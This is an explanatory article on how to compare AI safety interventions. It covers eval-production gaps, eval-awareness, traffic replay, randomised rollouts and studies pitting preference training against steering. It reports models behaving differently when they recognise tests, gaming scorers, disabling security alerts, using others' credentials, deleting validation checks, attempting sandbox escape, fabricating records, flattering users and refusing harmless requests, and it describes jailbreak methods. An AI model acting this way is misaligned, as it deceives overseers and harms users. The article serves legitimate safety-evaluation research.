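| Assign participants to arms by chance | Give every arm the same prompts instead, and assign by chance only when real users take part, as in a randomised rollout |
| Assign whole teams together if members may share the AI tool | Analyse related prompts as a group |
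| Plan for 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if no earlier estimate exists | Plan for the smallest change in failure rate worth acting on |
| Report effect sizes and intervals as well as p-values | Carries over unchanged |
| Measure participants' experience with AI | Irrelevant unless people use the system during the test |

The stricter significance level suits only some comparisons of safety interventions. The guidelines recommend 0.005 for new claims because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to find something by chance. At that level, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 3,900 trials per arm instead of 2,300. The extra trials are worth running for a published claim that one training method is safer than another, since other people will build on it. But 0.005 is too strict for a developer choosing between two system prompts that cost the same and refuse equally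 often. She has to use one of them, so she should pick the one that leaked less, even if the p-value is 0.2.

The guidelines allow weaker thresholds for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 participants per group. Researchers who test models shouldn't count prompts as participants to qualify. A comparison of two training methods with 10,000 prompts and three training runs per group has a sample size of three per group for this purpose.

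## Carrying the comparison into the deployed system

A larger test estimates more precisely how each arm does on the test, but that may still be a poor guide to ordinary use. The shop's real customers word things differently from the test's author, come back the next day and pass tricks to one another. The chatbot may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. To learn whether the winning intervention would also win in the shop, the developer needs evidence from the deployed system, which is the model with its prompts, tools, filters and users.

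### OpenAI's study of warnings

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied behaved worse in a safety test than in similar real situations. Researchers have mostly worried about the opposite, that a model will recognise a safety test and behave better than usual. OpenAI published the study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, on 3 November.

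The test gives an agent a long task in which it encounters something like a warning or a restriction and has to decide what to do. For instance, a coding agent might find a note against running a script on the live database. The real cases came from de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to the news site Infobae, the models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use.

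In their written reasoning, the models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. But their behaviour depended more on what they thought the test was measuring. Attempts succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, 61.3% when the model correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, and 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection. The two objectives are easy to confuse because a warning in a file can look like an injected instruction.

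These percentages don't establish cause, because the objective may have been easier to guess in cases that were easier anyway. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect on its success rate, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

The paper acknowledges that six models are a small sample and that test cases could be matched to real ones only approximately. The approximate matching seems more serious, because people who write tests tend to write difficult cases, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than awareness. The experiment can't rule this out, because it took place entirely inside the test. The study also covers only one kind of safe behaviour.

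There is also evidence for the more familiar direction. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. The two findings are compatible, because a model may behave better than usual when it correctly infers that a test is looking for misbehaviour, and worse when it infers the wrong objective.

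### How the gap can reverse a ranking

For a comparison, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is the same in every arm. If the gap is the success rate in ordinary use minus the success rate in the test, then for arms A and B

difference in ordinary use = difference in the test + (gap A − gap B)

When the gaps are equal, the last term is zero and the test gives the right answer. These invented figures show what happens when they aren't:

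| Arm | Warnings heeded in the test | Warnings heeded in ordinary use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46% | 75% | 29 points |
| System prompt | 66% | 78% | 12 points |
| Preference training | 58% | 86% | 28 points |

The prompt wins by 8 points in the test but loses by 8 in ordinary use. This could easily happen if the prompt tells the agent to heed warnings. In the test, that instruction corrects a misunderstanding about the objective, much as Hsu and Arnesen did by naming the objective. The agent rarely has that misunderstanding in ordinary use, so the instruction has less to correct.

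The gaps in OpenAI's study differed by up to 27 points across six different models, enough to reverse almost any lead that one intervention is likely to have over another in a test. The gaps probably differ less between arms built on one model, but the study doesn't show how much less.

A shared gap may mislead even if it leaves the ranking intact. In the earlier example, the shop's classifier turned away 330 more honest customers than the prompt did for each extra leak it prevented. If both arms leaked only a quarter as often in ordinary use, the classifier would still leak less than the prompt, but it would turn away 1,320 more honest customers for each extra leak it prevented.

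Measuring the gaps precisely takes a lot of data. Even with 500 test cases and 500 real cases in each of two arms, the margin of error on the difference between the gaps is about 8 or 9 points. A developer who has real results for both arms doesn't need the test to choose between them, but she can use the gaps to judge how far to trust the test in her next decision. If the test and ordinary use have favored the same intervention in all five comparisons so far, she can rely on the test more in the sixth, at least for similar interventions.

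An easier precaution is to read what each arm's model writes about the purpose of the test. If one arm's model misreads the purpose in 60% of cases and another's in 20%, the tester should rewrite the test rather than drop the misread cases, because the intervention may have influenced which cases the model misread. She can also run the test twice, once as written and once with the objective stated, and see whether the same arm performs best both times.

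### Awareness is hard to measure

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports the idea that the perceived purpose of a test matters. On the FORTRESS dataset, Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Counting how often the model mentions a test would miss this difference.

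Such a count also misses awareness that the model never states. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it examined, and looked for unstated awareness in their internal activations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

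*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists suppressing the awareness as a proposed remedy, along with making tests more like deployment. Suppression is awkward in a head-to-head comparison. Doing it by steering the model's activations adds a second intervention to every arm, which may interfere with an arm that already uses steering.

Even a completely convincing test would not be enough. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a test in which a model designs a company's security infrastructure and believes the job is real. The result can still mislead if the company then uses the model in a different role. The shop has the same problem if every test conversation is in English but a third of its customers write in Spanish.

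Low rates of cheating on tests need similar care. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a startup that measured how often models exploited flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a model cheats less once it recognises a benchmark, its rate will be lower there than in ordinary work. A tester can check by giving the model the same tasks with and without a sentence that calls them a benchmark. A difference would show only that the sentence affects the model's behaviour, and finding none wouldn't prove that the model took the tasks for real work.

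### Replaying past traffic

Several methods bring a comparison closer to ordinary use, at increasing risk to users:

| Method | Requests | Shows how users react to the new version? | Can the new version harm users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying past traffic | Real, but old | No | No |
| Running a version unseen | Real and current | No | No, if its tools can't change anything |
| Randomised rollout | Real and current | Yes | Yes |
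| Staged rollout | Real and current | Yes | Yes, but few users at first |
| Incident monitoring | Real and current | Partly | Yes |

The first method tests the new model on conversations that users had with the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next answer. A model grader then counts the misbehaviour in those answers, and the resulting rate is a forecast that the team can check after release.

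OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested simulated deployment as a way to forecast misbehaviour rates in four GPT-5 series releases, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI froze the forecasts before looking at what had happened in production. The reported median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

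OpenAI's usual method uses difficult prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while replay predicted it 92% of the time. Prompts chosen because they made an older model misbehave are apparently a poor guide to how often a new one will.

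Replay had more trouble beating a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release. The team had predicted that replay would do better, and for GPT-5.4 it did on 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. Many of the rates had hardly changed, so the simpler forecast was a good guess. If two interventions also differ only slightly, replay may not reliably pick the better one.

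The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer GPT-5.4's own past conversations. Since the model and the conversations now matched those in the live product, any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay software and that product. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

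Anyone who replays traffic to compare interventions can run the same check on the current system, whose real failure rate is known. Errors in the replay software partly cancel if they affect every arm equally, and giving every arm the same conversations makes the comparison more precise. But if one intervention changes how often the model uses a tool, and the replay handles that tool badly, the error will mainly affect that arm.

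Agents are especially hard to replay, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model saw a real and an imitated record and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

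Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulation mainly to reject bad versions early. It can run 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), and has caught faulty tool calls this way. In these simulations, tools that would change something return artificial responses, so the simulations don't test delays, side effects or the behaviour of the bank's own systems. Nubank therefore bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

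Replay largely solves the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested, at least in chat. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but it labelled nearly all the traditional evaluations as tests.

Replay can't show how the user would have responded to the new version. Each replayed conversation contains the old version's earlier answers, and the new version writes only the next one. Suppose a thief sends the shop's chatbot five messages, each building on the last answer, and the chatbot would have refused the first under the new prompt. The replay of the fifth message still includes four helpful answers that the chatbot might never have given under that prompt. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful benefit from simulating more than one answer. This is reassuring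 for comparing successive models in one series, but less so for testing an intervention meant to change the course of a conversation.

### Running a new version unseen

A developer can also run a shadow deployment, which sends each live request to both the current version and the new one. The customer sees only the current version's answer, and the new version's answer is logged. This tests the new version on current requests, prices and stock levels, which a replay of last month's traffic may get wrong. It also shows the developer how slow the new version is when the shop is busy.

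The method suits classifiers particularly well. Suppose the shop runs a new classifier for a week without letting it block anything, and records that it would have blocked 640 of 10,000 requests. Staff read all 640 and find 96 attempts to extract addresses and 544 honest requests. The classifier would therefore have blocked about 5.5% of honest requests. To find the attempts that the classifier missed, staff would also have to read a sample of the requests it let through.

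With agents, the log becomes unreliable after the first action that would change something. If the unseen agent tries to issue a refund, the software has to stop it, since the customer would otherwise receive two, and everything after that depends on a refund that never happened. Long chats have a milder version of this problem, because the customer's second message responds to an answer the new version didn't write.

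In a parallel run, attackers never see the new version's refusals, so they don't look for ways round them. The run will therefore tend to overstate how well an easily evaded defence works.

### Randomised rollout

To learn how people react to an intervention, the developer has to let some of them use it. In a randomised rollout, the developer randomly assigns users or sessions to the arms, so the groups differ only by chance and by the intervention. This is the closest equivalent to a clinical trial and provides the best evidence on effectiveness. It can show whether over-refusal drives customers away, and whether a defence still works after attackers have had a month to study it.

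The developer first has to decide whether to assign sessions or whole accounts to each arm. If she assigns sessions, a thief can keep opening new ones until he gets the weaker arm. With two arms of equal size, he has a 97% chance of getting it at least once in five sessions. Assigning whole accounts makes this harder and keeps the chatbot consistent for honest customers.

The developer should also count leaks per customer assigned to each arm, including customers who left, because the intervention can't change how many people the computer assigned to it. Counting leaks per request can be misleading. Suppose the unprotected arm receives 100 fishing requests and leaks 5 addresses, while many thieves in the classifier arm give up after one refusal, so it receives only 30 requests and leaks 3. The classifier has prevented leaks, yet the leak rate per request is 10% with it and 5% without it.

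Users in different arms can affect one another. Suppose that without a classifier, thieves would steal 100 addresses a month from each half of the shop's accounts. The classifier protects one half and stops 40 of the 100 thefts there. The 40 blocked thieves all open new accounts. By chance, 20 are assigned to the unprotected half and succeed, while the other 20 are blocked again. The trial records 60 thefts in the protected half and 120 in the other, an apparent reduction of 50%. Protecting everyone would have cut thefts from 200 to 120, or by 40%.

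The bias can also run the other way. If someone finds a jailbreak in one arm and posts it online, people in both arms will use it, and the arms may look more alike than they would if kept separate. Assigning whole companies, regions or weeks to one version limits this mixing, but it leaves fewer independent units to analyse, so the trial needs to run longer.

### The trial that missed sycophancy

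In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users excessively. Tests with users had looked favourable. The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, by a critic of the company, blames the sycophancy on training with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

Random assignment can't prevent this kind of mistake. It ensures a fair comparison on the outcome the researchers chose, which here was what users liked. People often like flattery, so the harm could show up in the results as a benefit.

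In a hypothetical trial with 10,000 users in each arm, the new version raises the share of answers with a thumbs-up from 70% to 73%. Each arm also includes 300 conversations in which a user describes a reckless plan, and the new version raises the share of these in which the plan is praised from 10% to 25%. Both changes are large enough to detect, but detecting the second requires someone to find and grade those conversations. User ratings won't reveal it, because users may well be pleased to have their plans praised.

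The GPT-4o case also resembles using the same model grader to train one arm and to score the final test. If an intervention trains a model to win approval, approval is a biased measure of whether the intervention worked. A randomised rollout of a safety intervention therefore needs at least one outcome measure that wasn't used in training and doesn't depend on what the user noticed.

### Staged rollout and incident monitoring

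In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new version to a small group and expands the group if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes such a sequence, from isolated environments during research to closely monitored use inside the company and then public release.

A restricted release is mainly meant to limit damage, and it can work. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. Because few people had access and the company was monitoring the model, it could pause the model, build new tests from what had happened, strengthen the safeguards and restore access.

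A staged rollout is a poor comparison unless the developer plans it as one, because early users are often employees or enthusiasts, whose requests differ from other users'. Comparing the weeks before and after a release is no more reliable. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models' deployments. Changes to system prompts during a deployment may explain some of that variation, but they would also distort a before-and-after comparison.

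The developer can fix this with almost no extra work by picking the first 10% of users at random and comparing them with the other 90% over the same days. The first stage then becomes a randomised rollout. She can also keep a random 5% on the old version for a few weeks after everyone else has moved, to see whether the benefit lasts.

Incident monitoring continues after release, and its strength is that it finds failures nobody thought to test for. Infobae recounts a case inside OpenAI that few people would have put in a benchmark: a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts.

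Incident counts are much weaker evidence about which intervention is better. Twelve incidents in a million sessions is a lower rate than five in 200,000, so the developer needs to know how much each version was used. Incidents must also be equally likely to be detected in both versions. An intervention that comes with better logging may seem to cause incidents that the logging merely reveals. Flattery may go uncounted because users rarely complain about it.

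Later model updates can make any of these results out of date. Guan and colleagues saw DPO's lead over steering shrink after further training on harmless data, and a new model version may bring much larger changes. If the provider updates the model during a rollout, the developer should switch both arms to the new version together and report the results from before and after the update separately. After the trial, she can repeat the fixed tests and a replay with each update, and run a new rollout if the gap between the arms has narrowed.

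### Rare harms and adversarial audits

Serious failures are rare in real traffic. OpenAI says its replay experiments can detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. A randomised rollout would need far more than a million conversations to show which of two arms had fewer such failures.

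Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million conversations as suspicious. Staff grade all of those and find 30 failures. They also grade one in every hundred of the remaining 990,000 and find 2. Each of those 2 stands for 100 conversations, so the estimate is 30 + 200 = 230 failures. Most of that total is based on two conversations, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 750. The method works well only if the monitor flags nearly all the failures.

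Another option is to look for the failures deliberately. In its December 2026 account of measuring alignment, OpenAI describes combining three kinds of evidence. It uses fixed tests to compare models and detect known problems that have returned. It monitors models during training and real use, including use inside the company. It also runs adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for ways to make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that the audits found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and inventing records without telling the user.

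An audit shows that a failure is possible. It doesn't show how often the failure occurs in real use, and its results depend on the auditors' access and resources, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes in its report on the December account. If auditors find nine failures in one arm and three in another, the first arm may still be safer in practice, because its nine failures might require circumstances that never arise. The comparison is fair only if each arm gets the same auditors, access and budget.

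The developer can use each of the three kinds of evidence to check the others. When an audit finds that an arm uses other people's credentials, she can search her logs for real cases and then add the situation to the fixed tests. If the arms rank differently in the tests and in the logs, she should suspect the tests first, since newer models are better at recognising them. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that even replayed conversations can be recognisable as tests if the imitated tools respond inconsistently.

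### Consent and withheld safeguards

Replaying traffic means reusing people's conversations. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats and business accounts. This protects privacy, but the forecasts apply best to the users whose conversations were included. If people who discuss their health are more likely to opt out, a replay will underestimate how often the model gives medical advice.

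Agreeing to the use of one's data is also different from agreeing to use a less safe product. A sentence in the terms of service is probably enough for a trial of two similar system prompts, but it is a weak basis for a trial in which one arm might encourage a suicidal user. Some of the people at risk never use the chatbot, so a user's consent can't cover them. For example, the chatbot might leak a customer's address to her violent former partner.

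Medical researchers face the same question when they decide whether a control group may go without a treatment. They usually require equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which group will do better. If a safeguard very probably prevents grave or irreversible harm, withholding it from some users to measure its effect is unacceptable, however useful the result would be. A company shouldn't switch off its chemical weapons classifier for a random 1% of accounts, though it could reasonably do so with a filter for mild swearing.

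The developer can often learn nearly as much without withholding anything. She can keep the current safeguard in every arm and randomise only the addition, which tests whether the addition improves on what she already has. That is usually what she wants to know. If she can't introduce a safeguard everywhere at once, she can choose by lot who gets it first, so that nobody waits longer than necessary for the sake of the trial. She should also decide in advance how many serious incidents would end the trial early, and give someone outside the team the authority to stop it.

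The safest way to test a cheaper classifier is to run it in parallel with the expensive one it might replace. Both classify the same requests, but only the expensive one's decisions take effect, so users stay protected. As in McNemar's test, staff need to read only the requests on which the two disagree. Suppose the cheap classifier would have let through 40 dangerous requests that the expensive one blocked, and would have blocked 35 that the expensive one let through. The two are then about equally good, and the 40 requests never reached the model because the expensive classifier was still in use.

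## Reading the comparisons made so far

Most published comparisons used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none assigned real users to different interventions. These conditions are far from those of a rollout, but the results still support some choices. With a few thousand good preference pairs, preference training beats steering by a wide margin. The choice of preference-training algorithm seems to matter less than the quality of the tuning and the training data. A system prompt can protect a model about as well as more elaborate methods in a short exchange, but much less well in a long one. Evidence on deception in large commercial models is more limited because few people outside the companies can retrain those models.

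### Four ways to train on preferences

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual algorithm for RLHF. It starts with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point, because it can otherwise learn to produce odd answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

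DPO does without the reward model. For each pair of answers it computes

loss = −log σ(β × (r_better − r_worse))

where r is the logarithm of an answer's probability now divided by its probability before training, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two values of r. Both are zero at the start, so the loss is 0.69. If r has risen to 2 for the better answer and fallen to −3 for the worse one, the loss with β at 0.1 is 0.47. With a smaller β, the model has to move further before the loss levels off.

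KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, trains a model on single answers marked good or bad, which are easier to collect than pairs. Its objective is based on Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) trains the model to imitate the better answer while raising the odds of that answer relative to the worse one. Unlike the other three, it doesn't use the starting model as a reference.

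### The four methods on one model

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared all four on LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. All four arms started from the same instruction-following copy of the model and trained on the same mixture of general and safety examples. Another arm, called best-of-16, used no preference training. Instead, the starting model wrote 16 answers and PPO's reward model picked one.

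The researchers sent each arm harmful requests from three sources, one of which had also supplied the safety training data. A larger model judged the answers. These are the shares of harmful requests that each arm wrongly accepted at a low temperature:

| Arm | Same source as the training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
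| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The four trained arms were within 6 points of one another on familiar requests but up to 50 points apart on DataAdvisor, an unfamiliar set. ORPO accepted half of the harmful requests in that set, but a developer who tested only on requests like her training data would have concluded that it was just a little worse than the others.

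DPO and PPO are clearly ahead of the other two here, but choosing between them is hard. DPO did better on two of the sources and PPO on the third. At a higher temperature, their DataAdvisor scores were almost equal (2.4% and 2.0%). The paper reports one figure per arm and no spread between training runs, so small gaps mean little.

DPO also made the model wordy, which a safety score would not measure. This helped when the model refused a harmful request, since long refusals often included a constructive alternative, but answers to ordinary questions were longer than they needed to be. PPO had the best balance between detailed refusals and concise ordinary answers.

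Janiak and colleagues tested for over-refusal with ordinary instructions, such as estimating how long it takes to paint a room, and every arm had a false refusal rate of 2.2% or less at the low temperature. Guan and colleagues used harmless requests that look harmful, and their DPO models refused 28% of them on average. The models also differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of requests.

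The study's main weakness is its tuning. The paper describes tuning only for PPO. The researchers adjusted PPO's drift penalty after seeing false refusals rise steeply on the evaluation set, which gave PPO some advantage on that set.

### What equal tuning does to the ranking

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned much more thoroughly in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight algorithms that, like DPO, train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With each algorithm, they first trained the model to follow instructions and then trained it on preferences. In each of their main settings, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates.

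The main outcome was a win rate, meaning how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed comparison model, corrected for answer length. A model with three billion parameters scored 5.0% before preference training and between 10.3% and 11.4% after it, depending on which of the eight algorithms was used. The confidence intervals for the eight algorithms overlapped, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer one over another.

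A difference did appear at eight billion parameters, where the four pairwise algorithms scored between 26.8% and 28.3% and the four pointwise ones between 20.8% and 23.2%. Pairwise algorithms, including DPO and ORPO, depend only on the gap between the better and the worse answer, while pointwise algorithms push the better answer up and the worse one down separately. The researchers later found the same difference between the two types on mathematical problems with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

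Tuning mattered more than any of this. ASFT, one of the pointwise algorithms, originally had no β setting. On a summarising task, adding β and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. Once tuned, all eight algorithms scored between 87.2% and 92.6% on that task. A researcher who had run ASFT in its original form would have reported a large difference between algorithms, almost all of it due to the missing β.

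The study doesn't measure safety directly, because its judges chose the answer they preferred without assessing whether it was harmful. Models trained with two different algorithms could write equally popular answers and still handle a jailbreak differently. But the study does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a new preference-training algorithm is safer than DPO. That claim is weak unless they tuned DPO as thoroughly as the new algorithm.

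### Why ORPO came last in one study and near the top in the other

ORPO had the weakest safety results of the four trained methods in the LLaMA-7B study, but it matched DPO in the larger tuning study.

ORPO's original loss includes a term for imitating the better answer. Gorbatovski and colleagues used ORPO with and without that term to train a model that could already follow instructions. The win rate was 13.4% with the term and 24.1% without it, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Janiak and colleagues also started ORPO from a model that could already follow instructions, and they kept the imitation term, the combination that did worse in that test. They suspected that the term was a problem but did not run ORPO without it.

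So ORPO probably came last because of how the researchers set it up. Neither study tested whether removing the term also makes ORPO safer, and a developer who likes ORPO for its low memory use should run that test before ruling it out. KTO may have done poorly because it learns from single answers, like the pointwise algorithms, which also did worse than DPO at eight billion parameters.

Better data may matter more than a better algorithm. Guan and colleagues used DPO to train the same small model on a full set of 63,094 pairs and, separately, on only the 5,406 pairs that contained one safe and one unsafe answer. An attack that forbids the model's usual words of refusal succeeded 9.9% of the time after training on the full set and 0.3% of the time after training on the smaller one.

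### Preference training against steering

Guan and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence on whether to train a model or steer it, because every arm used the same 5,406 pairs. They tested three kinds of steering. Contrastive activation addition adds the average difference between activations for safe and unsafe answers. Probe-based steering trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of activation apart, then pushes the model's activations towards the safe side. Flow-based steering trains a small network to move activations from unsafe to safe in several steps, so the push can differ between requests.

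The AIM jailbreak succeeded about as often with either of the first two interventions as with no intervention. Only flow-based steering was competitive with DPO, but it lowered the average score on a knowledge test from 0.659 to 0.616. The steered model also refused 28% of harmless requests that looked harmful, about as many as the DPO model and more than the original model's 21%.

After further training on harmless data, DPO's lead over flow-based steering shrank under AIM but went from 18 to 21 points under the attack that forbids words of refusal.

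Averages over three models also hide how much the result depends on the model. These are the AIM success rates before and after the harmless training:

| Arm | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 83% → 85% | 17% → 39% | 23% → 96% |
| Flow-based steering | 65% → 78% | 15% → 10% | 12% → 93% |
| DPO | 1% → 41% | 0% → 3% | 7% → 87% |

DPO's protection survived almost intact on the Llama model but nearly disappeared on the largest Qwen model, where steering's protection nearly disappeared too. A business that customises a model can't tell from the average which result to expect, so it has to repeat the test on its own model after its own training.

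DPO's effect on over-refusal varied in the same way. The average rise of 7 points came almost entirely from the smallest model, whose refusals of harmless requests went from 48% to 69%. On the Llama model, DPO reduced successful attacks to zero while refusals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 11% to 9%, so safety training doesn't always increase over-refusal.

### How far the steering arms had a fair trial

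Steering appeared to have one advantage, which was that it needed less data. With the carefully chosen pairs and the smallest model, success rates for the attack that forbids words of refusal were as follows, compared with 34.9% for no intervention:

| Training pairs | DPO | Flow-based steering |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
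| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

The results strongly support training the model when a developer has a few thousand pairs. They also seem to favor steering with a few hundred, but that conclusion is doubtful. DPO made two passes over the data in batches of 256, so with 200 pairs it adjusted the model's weights only about twice. Flow-based steering made ten passes over the same pairs in much smaller batches, which comes to hundreds of adjustments. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets also meant more training. DPO may have done badly with 200 pairs because it made so few adjustments.

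Other choices worked against steering. The researchers fixed its strength in advance and used 64 prompts to choose which of four layers to apply it to. In a later search on the 14-billion-parameter model, increasing the strength of flow-based steering at one layer cut successful attacks from 26% to 17% without making the model refuse more harmless requests. That is still probably not enough to match DPO. More strength didn't always help, either. With contrastive activation addition at one layer of the Llama model, the strongest setting raised successful attacks from 39% to 62%.

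The same search shows how easily tuning can select the wrong version. On the Llama model, AIM succeeded 8% of the time with flow-based steering at layer 8 and 15% of the time with steering at layer 16. After harmless training, it succeeded 71% of the time with steering at layer 8 and 10% of the time at layer 16. Choosing the layer by its first score would have selected the one that failed after an update. If the developer expects to update the model, the rule for choosing settings should include a test after an update.

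The study's attacks were fixed templates, and some arms had only one training run. DPO's lead over steering is large enough to hold despite a good deal of noise. But because the study has no prompting arm, it doesn't show whether either method works better than a well-written system prompt.

### Steering a model to refuse less

Developers also use steering in the other direction, to stop a model refusing harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five ways of doing this on models with up to eight billion parameters. One request they wanted the model to answer was how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

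Goyal and Daumé checked each method for three kinds of side effect. They measured damage to general ability by testing fluency, knowledge and mathematics. They also tested whether the model still refused plainly harmful requests, and whether it still refused them when they came with a jailbreak. None of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed had included the jailbreak check.

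All five methods reduced over-refusal and largely passed the first two checks. They all failed the third, because steered models were substantially easier to jailbreak. Two precautions against this did not solve the problem. One method finds a direction in the activations for wrongful refusals and another for proper refusals, then removes from the first whatever it shares with the second. The other four methods had versions that also trained on properly refused requests.

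A second experiment had a similar result. The researchers steered models to rely on a supplied document rather than on what they had learned in training, which is useful when the document contains newer information. The steering worked, but it also made the models more likely to rely on irrelevant or misleading text.

The finding is a persuasive warning because five quite different methods failed in the same way. It is less useful for choosing an alternative, because every method tested used steering. A system prompt that asks the model to be less cautious might create the same vulnerability, and harmless fine-tuning sometimes does. In the study by Guan and colleagues, such fine-tuning on average reduced the DPO models' refusals of harmless requests from 28% to 18% but made the models much easier to jailbreak. Comparisons should therefore include a jailbreak test whenever an intervention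 lowers over-refusal, even if the intervention isn't aimed at jailbreaks.

### Constitutional adapters against system prompts

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) includes a prompting condition, which the other steering studies lack. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude that sets out the values it wants the model to have. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 documents based on this constitution, some giving advice on difficult dilemmas and others telling stories about an AI that behaves well. They used these documents to train small add-ons that changed either a model's weights or its activations. The documents contained no jailbreaks or openly harmful requests.

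They also trained a second set of add-ons on documents about careful work with no ethical content. This set is the comparator trained further on ordinary data. These add-ons made models easier to jailbreak, so any good effect of the constitution had to overcome a bad effect of the training itself. The researchers then subtracted the second add-on from the first to remove whatever the two had in common, and they call the result a constitutional adapter.

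The adapters were compared with two system prompts, one about preventing misuse and one summarising the constitution, and with a simple form of steering towards refusal. Most of the results are for Qwen3.5-4B, with three training runs for each adapter. The prompts, the steering and the adapters all did about equally well against four fixed jailbreaks in a short context.

The prompts became less effective as the context grew. When long passages from old books separated the system prompt from the attack, the prompted model eventually did worse than a model with no prompt at all. The adapters and the steering kept working, probably because they act on every word the model processes, while the model must divide its attention between a prompt and everything that follows it.

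The interventions differed most in conversations. In two attacks that escalate over several turns, adapters raised the share of successful defences by about 30 percentage points, more than three times as much as steering did, and the prompts also did much worse than the adapters. In tests that gave the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, adapters and steering both helped, but the prompts had no significant effect. One exception was an office scenario in which the model could leak embarrassing information, where the prompt based on the constitution beat the ordinary safety prompt, though the adapters beat both.

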